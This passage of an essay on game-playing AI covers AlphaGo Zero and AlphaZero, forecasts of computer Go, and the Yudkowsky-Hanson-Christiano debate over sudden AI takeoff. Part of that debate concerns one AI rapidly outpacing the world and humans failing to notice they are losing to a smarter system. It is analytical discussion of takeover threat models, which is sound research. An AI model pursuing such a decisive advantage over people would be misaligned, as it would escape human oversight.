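loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + c × ‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result. The second is smallest when the network gives each move the same probability as the search did. The third discourages large values of the network's weights, θ, which helps prevent the network from merely memorizing its training games.

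The loop works because searching usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network learns to guess what the search would have found, and the next search starts from better guesses. In the 1950s, Samuel's checkers program similarly adjusted its scores towards the results of a search. But AlphaGo Zero also learned which moves to consider, and nobody had to supply it with features.

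AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it had surpassed the version that beat Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Seoul match. It ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48.

These hours understate how much practice the program needed, which was far more games than any person needs. Each move took about 0.4 seconds, and Dean puts a typical game at 150 moves, so 4.9 million games contain roughly nine years of thinking time. DeepMind fitted this into three days by playing many games at once. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

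After three hours of training, the program played like a beginner, focusing greedily on capturing stones. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. But it learned the "ladder", a long capturing sequence that people learn early, only much later. It also rediscovered standard corner sequences and eventually preferred others that were new to professionals. For this reason, David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, describes self-play as a creative process in *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

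DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. It beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. The paper puts the successive programs on one Elo scale:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network with no search | 3,055 |
| Version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| Version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | 5,185 |

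Silver and colleagues concluded that pure reinforcement learning is "fully feasible, even in the most challenging of domains". The computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote in an accompanying article that systems trained this way can perform much better than ones that rely on human expertise, Axios reported in *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

The evidence for self-play is strong. DeepMind trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games alone. This network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. The evidence that human data was holding AlphaGo back is weaker. AlphaGo Master used human data with the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, and it finished only 327 Elo points behind. In a separate test, two changes to the network's design added around 600 points each. Better network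 design therefore probably accounts for most of AlphaGo Zero's 1,446-point lead over the version that beat Lee, although many readers remember the paper for removing the human games.

The phrase "most challenging of domains" is also an overstatement. Go is among the hardest board games, but its rules are exact, a program can simulate it perfectly, and the winner is undisputed.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero applied the same loop to chess, shogi and Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) allowed for draws and removed tricks that depended on the symmetry of the Go board. They used the same settings for all three games, except that they scaled the amount of random exploration to the number of legal moves.

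AlphaZero overtook the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training, the shogi program Elmo after less than two hours, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee after eight hours. Training used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network, so the four hours of chess training would have taken a single chip more than two years.

In a match of 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also won 90 of 100 shogi games against Elmo, with eight losses and two draws. In the chess match, Stockfish had one minute per move and one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. For a later match of 1,000 games, DeepMind gave it 32 gigabytes and a normal time limit of three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest.

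AlphaZero's 64% score in the first match corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, and its 57% in the second to about 50. Frequent draws compress the scale in top-level chess, so these figures may understate the difference. Even so, AlphaZero was a modest improvement on Stockfish, the best existing chess program. It was impressive because it did without Stockfish's evaluation function and search rules, which people had developed over decades.

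AlphaZero also searched more selectively than Stockfish, examining about 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's roughly 70 million. Silver and colleagues compared this to the humanlike search that Shannon had proposed, and it does look like the type B program he preferred in 1950. This selectivity answers part of McCarthy's complaint that chess programs had succeeded by brute force. But 80,000 positions a second is still over 25,000 times Kasparov's estimated rate, and that comparison leaves out the millions of practice games AlphaZero played.

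### Bostrom's use of games

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, between the Atari player and AlphaGo. According to a table in its first chapter, programs were superhuman at checkers, backgammon, Othello, chess and Scrabble, and played Go at the level of a very strong amateur.

Bostrom observed that people had once expected chess to require deep thought, but a surprisingly simple algorithm had turned out to be enough. He found it tempting to speculate that general reasoning, or some key ability involved in programming, might also need only a simple algorithm that nobody had found yet. He did not argue that machines good at so many games must be close to general intelligence.

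Bostrom and the sceptic who defends the AI effect both start from how little chess turned out to need, but Bostrom's point suggests that people may be overestimating what other abilities need too. AlphaZero gives him some support, because one short training loop replaced separate traditions of hand-built chess and shogi programs. But machines will tend to master first the abilities that simple algorithms can reproduce, so early successes are a biased sample of what intelligence requires. A simple algorithm may have been enough for Go because the game has the features Dean lists, exact rules and a clear result.

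Bostrom also noted that Go programs had reached the rank of 6 dan, a very strong amateur level, by 2012 and were improving by about one dan a year. If that continued, he wrote, they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

### Was Go ahead of the trend?

AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016, six to eight years earlier than Bostrom had estimated, depending on whether his decade is counted from 2012 or from the book's publication in 2014. Many people said something similar. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, had expected to wait about another ten years, and Elon Musk said in 2016 that experts had thought such a win was ten years away, according to *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), repeated the claim on the match's tenth anniversary, writing in *From games to biology and beyond* that the win came "a decade before many experts thought possible".

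Brundage, writing the day before the Lee match, doubted that "experts" as a group had ever thought this. He knew of no careful survey on the question. About a year earlier, Michael Bowling, a leading researcher on computer poker, had told him that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Another specialist recalled that game AI experts at a meeting had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. Coulom knew the subject as well as anyone, so his surprise is real evidence, but he may have been predicting how fast small teams like his own would progress.

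In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted that they would pass the best humans in four years. AlphaGo did so a year later than that. Yamashita and Bostrom both extended a trend in playing strength, but their dates differ by at least seven years, probably because they looked at different periods. Yamashita's data came soon after Monte Carlo tree search had produced rapid gains, while Bostrom assumed a steady gain of one dan a year. Brundage adds that progress slowed after 2011, so Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated the forecast in 2015. His forecast was nearly right, but partly because a later burst of progress made up for the slowdown.

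Brundage's main objection was that AlphaGo used much more hardware than its rivals. The largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 GPUs, which are chips well suited to neural networks. When DeepMind tested versions that differed only in hardware, their Elo ratings ranged from around 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional level. The smallest version, with one GPU and 48 processors, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, which had been among the best programs. Other groups were also improving quickly by adding neural networks. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on the Go server, and a program built by one or two people at Facebook, compared with 15 to 20 on AlphaGo's team, reached 5 dan.

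After these adjustments, much of AlphaGo's jump looks like the result of a large company suddenly spending more on a problem that hobbyists and small groups had been working on. Brundage also extrapolated the relationship between hardware and rating, and found that more thinking time alone might bring AlphaGo to about Lee's level.

The hardware explanation for AlphaGo's jump in strength has two problems. First, nobody had run Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster like AlphaGo's, as Brundage acknowledged, so nobody knew whether they would have improved as much. AlphaGo's advance may have been its ability to use that much hardware well. Second, hardware explains the results of 2015 better than those of 2017. AlphaGo Zero played on four TPUs and was far stronger than the version that used 48, so by then better algorithms had reduced the hardware a program needed during play, although training still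 required a great deal.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that Go programs took at least 30 years to progress from beginner to superhuman level. Her analysis for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, dates the first Go program to 1968. Programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and became superhuman in 2017. The early dates are uncertain because the first programs did not play in rated tournaments and their strength is an informed guess, but an error of a few years would hardly change the total.

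Progress looks much faster when measured from professional level. AlphaGo played at the level of a low-ranking professional in October 2015, and 15 months later it won 60 games in a row against the best players in the world. This is the best evidence for a discontinuity, since programs had previously gained about one dan a year.

| Measure | Result | What it implies about AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| Coulom's and similar expert opinions | A win about ten years away | Most of a decade early |
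| Bostrom's trend | 2022 to 2024 | Six to eight years early |
| Bowling's estimate | By about 2020 | On time |
| Yamashita's trend | 2015 | One year late |
| Strength on hardware like its rivals' | Slightly above the best earlier programs | A small advance |
| Low professional to beyond the best humans | 15 months | Much faster than before |
| Beginner to superhuman, in Grace's dates | At least 30 years | A slow passage through the human range |
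| AlphaGo Zero's training, from random play to beyond the Lee version | 36 hours | Fast by the clock, after decades of research |

The first four rows compare AlphaGo with forecasts, which differ from one another by more than most of them were wrong. "A decade early" therefore fairly describes what some well-informed people expected, but it describes the trend poorly. The last three rows are consistent with one another because they measure different things, namely a period of research by one company, the history of a field and a single run of a finished algorithm. The history of the field is the most relevant for predicting when AI will reach human level at some other skill, because a fast training run is possible only after someone has invented the algorithm. The 15 months matter more for predicting what happens once a program is close to the best people.

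How superhuman a Go program looks depends on the scale. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 1,446 Elo points over the version that beat Lee implies that the weaker player would win about one game in 4,000. Yet in 2026 the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo beat KataGo, a strong open-source program, by two games to one with a two-stone handicap, which is worth roughly one extra move, according to Lantz in *Go Lives*. Three games are a small sample, and an extra move is worth a lot between players of that strength. Still, the lead over the best human looks overwhelming when measured in games won and quite small in stones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson both drew on AlphaGo's record in their dispute over whether AI could take off suddenly, and much of their disagreement was over which of these measures to extrapolate.

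## 2016 to 2023: what AlphaGo was said to show about a sudden takeoff

Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Hanson, an economist, had been arguing about foom since 2008, first in blog posts and then in a live debate in 2011. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself so fast that within weeks or even hours it would be far smarter than anything else. Hanson expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow much faster, but thought many AI systems and their owners would improve together by trading with one another, so no single system would outgrow all the rest. Games were a side issue until AlphaGo, which looked to Yudkowsky like a small example of one project quickly pulling ahead of the others.

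### Why AlphaGo worried Yudkowsky and Deep Blue did not

On 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo was a sign that little time might remain before AGI. He wrote that Deep Blue's victory and robotic cars were not such signs.

Yudkowsky based his argument on how AlphaGo had learned. The search techniques that worked in chess do badly at Go, and human masters rely heavily on intuition built through practice. Yudkowsky thought people could develop this intuition because the learning algorithm of the human cortex generalizes well. If deep learning could acquire a similar intuition, and one network design could also learn many different Atari games, then researchers might be getting close to algorithms that generalize as the cortex does. He took AlphaGo as evidence that human intelligence is "not that complicated" and that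 existing algorithms had begun to capture some of its foundations, but he did not claim that deep learning itself would lead to AGI.

The argument from method gives a good reason to treat Deep Blue and AlphaGo differently. IBM could have built Deep Blue whether general learning was easy or hard, because people supplied its chess knowledge. A program that learns an intuition for Go is more likely to appear if general learning is easy, so AlphaGo is evidence that it is, with a likelihood ratio above 1. The strength of that evidence depends on whether AlphaGo learned the way people do. It needed far more practice than any person could get, which suggests that it reached a similar skill less efficiently.

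Yudkowsky said that before AlphaGo's result he had privately named above-trend Go play by a neural network as a warning sign, though nobody else can check this. He also publicly named a possible next sign, a similar jump in machine programming that would fall short of human level but reach tasks people had thought impossibly hard for AI. Machines later became capable programmers, mostly through language models, but he had set no date or test, so it is hard to say whether this was the jump he meant.

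He also concluded that AI progress can depart from a smooth trend even when no AI is improving itself. He based this on DeepMind's statement that AlphaGo had come a decade early, but that statement is a better description of some experts' expectations than of the trend.

### One firm's lead and the narrow human range

Yudkowsky (2016) made a fuller case in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, written during the match against Lee Sedol, beginning with how quickly AlphaGo had improved. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about AGI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. AlphaGo had beaten Fan in October and was beating Lee five months later, so Yudkowsky joked that it had taken only five months to go from landing one person on Mars to overpopulation. He expected something similar to happen later with a more general algorithm. A company would get an exciting result, add much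 more research effort and computing power, and have something much more powerful a few months later.

Yudkowsky also thought the match supported his view that progress would be local. He argued that DeepMind had overtaken everyone else with one big insight, even though it had published how the October version of AlphaGo worked. DeepMind reused Monte Carlo tree search, but as far as he knew it had not worked with the companies that sold Go programs, and it used few of the refinements they had accumulated. In 2008 he had pointed out to Hanson that AI companies did not trade components with each other, and Hanson had answered that they would once AI got better. Yudkowsky wrote that AI had since got better and the companies still did not trade components.

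In the foom scenario, a lead is dangerous because an AI that is good at AI research can use its advantage to increase that advantage. DeepMind's lead was real, but AlphaGo could not use its skill at Go to improve its own design or buy more chips, so people had to do both.

Yudkowsky's third claim was that human ability covers a small part of the possible range, so a program passes through it quickly. He wrote that the time when AI was about as good as the best Go players "was a week in late January". DeepMind had fixed the match date in advance, and AlphaGo was unlikely to be at exactly Lee's level on that date. He said a 3–2 result, for either player, would surprise him most.

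AlphaGo won 4–1, as he expected, but this is weak evidence. If two equally strong players play five games, one of them will win 4–1 or 5–0 about 38% of the time. Even taken at face value, an 80% score corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points, which is not overwhelming. Grace's finding that Go programs took at least 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman is better evidence about the width of the human range, and it counts against his view.

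Much of the essay used AlphaGo only as an illustration. Professional commentators had thought Lee was doing well in some of the early games. Yudkowsky suggested that Lee's chances had been falling steadily without anyone being able to see it, because AlphaGo maximized its probability of winning rather than its visible lead. People facing a much smarter AI might likewise not notice that they were losing. Even seeing the AI's moves might not help, just as an 11th-century builder could not tell from a diagram of an air conditioner that it would cool a house.

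Then Lee won the fourth game. Yudkowsky wrote in an added note that the result had surprised him and had "at least partially invalidated" the essay. He suggested that the games might have looked close because of a quirk of Monte Carlo search, and that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs". He also wrote that machines might remain partly superhuman but still beatable for longer than he had thought, which later work on beatable Go programs supports. He maintained that his illustrations still held for chess, where humans had been unable to challenge engines for years.

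### AlphaGo Zero and human knowledge

AlphaGo Zero gave Yudkowsky a stronger example. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published in October 2017, he argued that it favoured his position over Hanson's. Hanson had maintained that a new AI could not quickly overtake the world, because so much human ability rests on knowledge accumulated over centuries. AlphaGo Zero used none of what people had learned about Go and played better than any program before it.

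Yudkowsky also pointed to how, in two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so superhuman that DeepMind was losing interest. His case for foom had rested mainly on AI improving itself, but in Go, people had produced something that looked like foom just by improving and simplifying the program's design.

He anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system, in which a program can learn everything by playing against itself. He replied that people had still needed centuries to learn the game. He argued that his opponents would now have to assume that the real world contains vital facts that an AI cannot learn quickly, although people learn them from each other. He wanted them to write this assumption down and watch for evidence against it, because he thought the world would end if it was false.

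In the essay, Yudkowsky conceded that "AlphaGo clearly isn't a general AI", and that people obviously do something AlphaGo does not that makes them much more general. He also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He took this to mean that reality was even further from Hanson's view than his own view was. But evidence supports one hypothesis over another only if the first made the evidence more probable. Since Yudkowsky had bet against such fast progress, his argument works only if Hanson's view made it even less probable. The essay doesn't estimate how probable that progress was under either view.

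The details of AlphaGo Zero also fit one of Yudkowsky's claims better than the other. Better network design had helped a great deal, as he had said it would, but discarding human games had helped only modestly.

The three days of training are less relevant than they seem. In a reply quoted in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Katja Grace said she usually used "discontinuity" to mean one system doing much better than the previous one. A jump during a single system's training did not seem important to her unless it led to such a gap. By that standard, the relevant figure is the 327-point difference between AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano later estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year before AlphaGo. At that rate, the improvement would have taken a little over a year and a half, and DeepMind made it in less than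 a year.

### Hanson's reply: one more tool

Hanson agreed that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but he disputed that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world combined across tasks as varied as those in the world economy. He wrote that progress on particular tasks is often fast, but that average progress across all tasks has been slow. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates.

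Computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people on particular tasks. Programs sort lists far better than people can, and linear regression, a standard method of fitting a line to data, makes better predictions than people do in many fields. Hanson considered AlphaGo Zero, or the method behind it, an excellent new tool of this kind, but he doubted that it was the last one AGI would need, or close to the last.

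He also did not think that finding the last tool would be enough. In his account of software, people solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and the main difficulty is managing the complexity. A clever design can matter a great deal in one simple tool, but in a large system it matters much less than getting many details right. This was why he had said that architecture was not the key to AGI.

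Hanson acknowledged the opposing view that, once researchers have enough good tools, a few obvious combinations of them might do nearly every job in the economy, giving whoever finds the last tool an enormous advantage. He disagreed but accepted that nobody could easily prove either view wrong. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of the most broadly capable systems, arguably including the human brain. A single narrow program that uses mainly one simple tool would provide little evidence either way.

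A reader objected that AlphaGo Zero was more than just another tool, because it had done better by replacing a complicated combination of tools with a simpler one. The reader suggested that the same might happen outside Go. Hanson replied that he was treating it as the difference between having N simple tools and having N + 1. The reader was right that complexity turned out to be unnecessary in at least this case, but such cases are common in narrow tasks, and Hanson's claim was about broad ones.

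Another reader, who found Hanson more convincing, named two findings that would change his mind: a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and much the same throughout, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. AlphaGo Zero would be a single data point in that record. These criteria make the disagreement much easier to test than the original exchange did.

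Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* raises the further question whether Go strength also jumped inside DeepMind. If the company tried and discarded many designs, each a little better than the last, progress may have looked gradual to its staff. The answer matters to anyone who cares about smooth trends, but it doesn't affect Hanson's argument. He could accept a huge jump in Go because it is a single skill, whereas a city or a country has to do many things well.

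### Christiano's reply: hardly anyone had tried

Christiano also doubted that takeoff would be sudden, but for a different reason. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, because AI systems a little weaker than the most powerful ones would already be changing the economy. When he and Yudkowsky debated this in September 2021, Yudkowsky used AlphaGo as a counterexample. He argued that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go with only a small amount of new technology, so an earlier system with 95% of the necessary technology may have much less than 95% of the effect. He made the same argument about chimpanzees, whose brains are very similar to ours but who have come nowhere near reaching the moon.

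In a published conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano answered that Go had progressed so much because "there was extremely little investment in playing better go". A large company could get far ahead just by making a serious attempt, which is much harder in a field where many well-funded teams are competing.

Christiano also tried to measure the jump, at first in handicap stones. Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980 and had reached 4 or 5 dan, a strong amateur level, in 2012. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui less than four years later was 4 or 5 stones stronger. About one of those stones came from extra hardware, so the gain was roughly on trend. Later versions gained about another eight stones. Christiano put the final system about five years ahead of its nearest competition.

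Yudkowsky distrusted this measure. Elo was the obvious scale, he said, and he worried that somebody had looked back for a scale on which the jump would disappear. He asked what the history of chess would look like if people measured it in pawn handicaps. Christiano explained that by a stone he just meant a fixed number of Elo points, about 230, and that his graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. But he did the calculation again in Elo:

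1. DeepMind put its best program about 3,200 points above the best of 2012.
2. At the earlier rate of 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress.
3. It took about five years, so the program was 11 years ahead of schedule.
4. Extra hardware during play accounts for at least two of those years, and ratings based on self-play exaggerate differences between very strong programs.

This suggested seven to nine years, and his overall best guess was ten, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5". Christiano therefore conceded much of Yudkowsky's claim about the size of the jump. His argument still holds because it was about why the jump was possible, but it now had to account for a larger jump, since a large company's spending had produced about a decade of progress.

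Christiano and Yudkowsky summed up their disagreement as whether AGI will be more like an innovation or an industry. An innovation can appear suddenly, but Christiano argued that it usually starts out too weak to matter much and becomes an industry as people improve it. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, had to get much better before it was important. Yudkowsky could point to the atomic bomb, which Christiano accepted as close to the most extreme case in history. Even the bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that was spending more on weapons than any other. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky's general answer was that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know which measure to graph, even if it did not look gradual at the time.

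In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky tested their views against a new result, EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky's first reaction was that it flatly contradicted Christiano's view, because DeepMind had worked hard on a similar program, MuZero, which by one estimate needed four times as much play to do as well. Christiano replied that MuZero had not been designed to learn from so little play. A small academic group held the previous record, and EfficientZero had mostly combined that group's method with MuZero's search. He guessed that the field had improved by factors of about four, two and four in successive years, so he did not find another factor of four shocking.

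Christiano's argument in the exchange depended on an assumption he called load-bearing, that AGI will come from a crowded, well-funded part of the field. If it came from a neglected area, as EfficientZero did, his own reasoning would allow a large jump. Yudkowsky thought the decisive work might well be something few people had pursued since a prototype two years earlier. AlphaGo cannot settle this disagreement, because it shows only that jumps happen in neglected areas, which both men accepted. The enormous growth in AI spending since 2021 has made Christiano's assumption more plausible for mainstream methods, though it can't rule out a breakthrough elsewhere.

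### What linear Elo means

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, tested the argument from speed against a much longer record than AlphaGo's. His series of posts for Princeton CITP includes *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), and in the post before it he graphed computer chess ratings since the 1980s. The ratings had risen along a nearly straight line, by about 50 Elo points a year, even though computing power had grown by about 60% a year and chess algorithms had also improved exponentially.

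Felten used this against Good's claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Suppose designing machines is like playing chess, so that multiplying the designer's intelligence only adds a fixed amount to its performance. Then the rate at which intelligence I grows is proportional to its logarithm:

dI/dT = k × log I

Here T is time and k is a constant. In the long run, I grows roughly like T × log T, barely faster than a straight line. Felten thought it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns of this kind, but he did not claim to know that it does.

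Some readers objected that a straight line in Elo is really exponential progress. They were right about the odds. The Elo formula for the expected score can be rearranged to give the ratio of the points a player wins to the points it loses:

odds = 10^(d/400)

A gain of 50 points multiplies this ratio by 10^(0.125), or 1.33. A program that improves at Felten's rate therefore raises its odds against an opponent of fixed strength by a third every year, and doubles them about every two years and five months. The table follows a program that starts level with such an opponent.

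| Years | Elo lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 30 | 1,500 | 5,600 to 1 | 99.98% |

The same 30 years of progress in chess are linear in Elo, exponential in odds, and almost flat in expected score after the first 16 years. All three descriptions are correct. So calling the progress "linear" or "exponential" means very little without naming the scale and explaining why it matters for the question at hand.

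Felten accepted that the two scales make identical predictions. He defended Elo as the natural one because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about AI. The US Chess Federation also divides players into classes 200 points wide. This is a good reason to use Elo for human chess players, but it doesn't show that 200 points represents the same amount of intelligence everywhere on the scale. One reader went further and argued that we can only know which of two players is better, so any number is arbitrary. Felten partly agreed about chess, but pointed out that other tasks have more natural measures, such as an image-recognition program's error rate.

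Felten's conclusion about the intelligence explosion depends less on the scale than his critics supposed. In 30 years at 60% a year, computing power grows by a factor of about 1.3 million, while the odds in the table grow by a factor of 5,600, or roughly as computing power raised to the power 0.6. If machine design followed that rule, the equation would become dI/dT = k × I^0.6, and intelligence would eventually grow like T^2.5. That is much faster than Felten's T × log T but still slower than exponential growth. This calculation also attributes all the gains to computing, although some came from better algorithms, so the true effect of computing was smaller.

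A more serious weakness of Felten's argument is that it relies on chess programs, which do not design their successors. The graph shows what human programmers achieved with faster computers, not how much better a smarter machine would be at building machines. The argument refutes the claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but it does not rule one out.

Chess is also a poor model because it has a ceiling. Felten estimated that a program making a non-optimal move only once every two games would score at least 25% against a perfect player, so it could be no more than about 200 rating points weaker. He cited research that put perfect play at around 3,600, with Stockfish at around 3,400 and AlphaZero perhaps at 3,500, and he expected ratings to level off within a few years. In most real work, such as medical research, nobody knows of a limit so close to what people can already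 do.

### Scoring the predictions

In 2023, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviewed about 700 pages of the original debate and its follow-ups to compare how well the two men's predictions had done. The test was whose readers would have been more surprised by the following 15 years.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
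| Which will come first, AI or computer emulations of scanned human brains? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Will AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI project help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Can a good design do without accumulated human knowledge? | Largely | No | Unclear |
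| Will simple designs generalize widely? | Perhaps yes | Perhaps no | Too vague to score |

The post concluded that Hanson had done a little better, though the result could be anywhere from a tie to a clear win for him. Computing power counted heavily in that judgment. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, but researchers made most of their progress by running neural networks on far more hardware. According to figures quoted in the discussion, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a fixed level of image recognition by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2020, while the computing used in training runs grew more than 10,000-fold.

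Readers challenged several of the verdicts. On computing power, one argued that researchers in 2008 would have got further with today's papers than with today's chips, because they would not have known what to do with the chips. On sharing, the post pointed out that people now routinely reuse parts of one neural network in another and can even merge two networks by averaging their weights. Critics answered that such merging usually works only if the networks started from the same early training, and that companies still train most new language models from scratch. On improvements, a reader thought the post got Yudkowsky's claim wrong. In this reader's view, Yudkowsky meant changes that an AI makes to its own way of thinking, which would be useless to an AI with different weights, while the post counted general design advances by human researchers.

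These objections could turn one or two of Hanson's wins into draws. The verdict on computing power is the hardest to overturn, because Yudkowsky had repeatedly said that large amounts were unnecessary.

AlphaGo Zero bears directly on only one row of the table, the value of human knowledge, and the post declared no winner on that row. It counted AlphaGo Zero in Yudkowsky's favour. As evidence on the other side, it cited DeepMind's StarCraft II program, which needed human games to get started, and language models, which were far more general than any game player and learned from a large share of everything people have written. It also cited OpenAI's Dota 2 program, but that program learned by self-play. One commenter would have given the point to Hanson. The same commenter gave Yudkowsky a clear advantage on how soon AI would arrive and how general its designs would be, and Hanson a clear advantage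 on the importance of computing power and huge investments.

The last row shows how hard such scoring is. Yudkowsky later said he had argued in the debate that simple designs would generalize across many tasks, and that language models had proved him more right than he had expected. He recalled pointing out that people design cars even though no part of the brain evolved for it. The post's search of the text did not find that argument, and what it found was too ambiguous to score.

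Yudkowsky also changed his mind about what rapid gains would require. He had thought they would take tricks such as self-improvement, but simple systems were becoming much more capable just by using more computing power. This made it more plausible to him that AI might stay for a while at impressive but not superintelligent levels before any foom begins.

A reader of the post distinguished astrologers, who write things that will later look like correct predictions, from forecasters, who actually make them. The reader added that if people still argue about the result afterward, the prediction may have been astrology. Yudkowsky and Christiano did eventually find a question they could settle. They published different probabilities that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky's was higher, and AI systems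 reached that standard in 2025. One such result is only modest evidence, but because both men published their probabilities, nobody has to argue about what they had predicted.

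## 2017 to 2021: the case that games are too unlike the world

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano argued mostly about how to extrapolate from AlphaGo. Other researchers doubted that anyone should extrapolate far from it, because Go is so different from most of what people use intelligence for. Some of their objections are about Go, and others are about AlphaGo or the conclusions people drew from its win.

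### What makes Go easy for a machine

The AI researcher Andrey Kurenkov wrote in *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* that Go belongs to "the simplest category of AI problems". A move always has the same effect, both players see the whole board, and nothing changes while a player thinks. Programmers know all the rules, and a computer can simulate a game with little computation and score it easily. In his view, the only difficulty left is the huge branching factor. He also called Go "single-agent", a loose description of a two-player game, although a program that learns by self-play does supply its own opponent.

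Other activities lack different items on this list. The entries for driving and research are generalizations, and both have exceptions.

| Property | Go | Poker | Driving | Scientific research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action always has the same effect | Yes | No, because of the shuffle | No | In mathematics, but rarely in experiments |
| The player sees everything relevant | Yes | No | No | No |
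| The situation waits while the player thinks | Yes | Yes | No | Usually |
| People know all the rules | Yes | Yes | No, because other road users are unpredictable | No, and finding them is often the aim |
| Simulation is cheap and exact | Yes | Yes | Cheap but inexact | Seldom |
| Success is easy to score | Yes | Yes, in money | No | Sometimes, as when a computer checks a proof |

Poker lacks the first two properties, yet machines learned to win at it. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon, beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em by $1.7 million over 20 days, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). Dice had not kept machines from playing backgammon well either. In the early 1990s TD-Gammon came within one point of a former world champion over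 40 games.

Kurenkov cited the video game Dota 2 as a fairly similar problem that was still "far beyond our grasp". In April 2019 an OpenAI program beat the world champion team at a version with fewer characters. His list therefore mixes obstacles that programs were already overcoming with more serious ones. Driving and most research lack the exact simulator and clear score that Go, poker, backgammon and Dota 2 all have.

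### The simulator and the score

Self-play is useful practice only if the simulated world behaves like the real one. Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of the main AI research association, said in ASU Now's *AI taught itself to beat us at our own game* (2017) that few real tasks allow unlimited self-play with a perfect simulator. Chelsea Finn, who trained robot arms at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that an arm can learn basic physics in simulation, but simulations miss the details of touch, so it needs real practice to screw on a bottle cap. A simulated road may also leave out odd events, such as a bird flying straight at a car's camera.

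Game researchers knew that games differ from the world. Canaan and colleagues recount that Gerald Tesauro, who wrote TD-Gammon, suggested using his method for robot control and financial trading, but warned that it might struggle there because it would lack data and a model to predict what each action would do. Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality* quotes DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as saying in 2018 that board games are "quite easy in some ways" because the rules for getting from one state to the next are so well specified.

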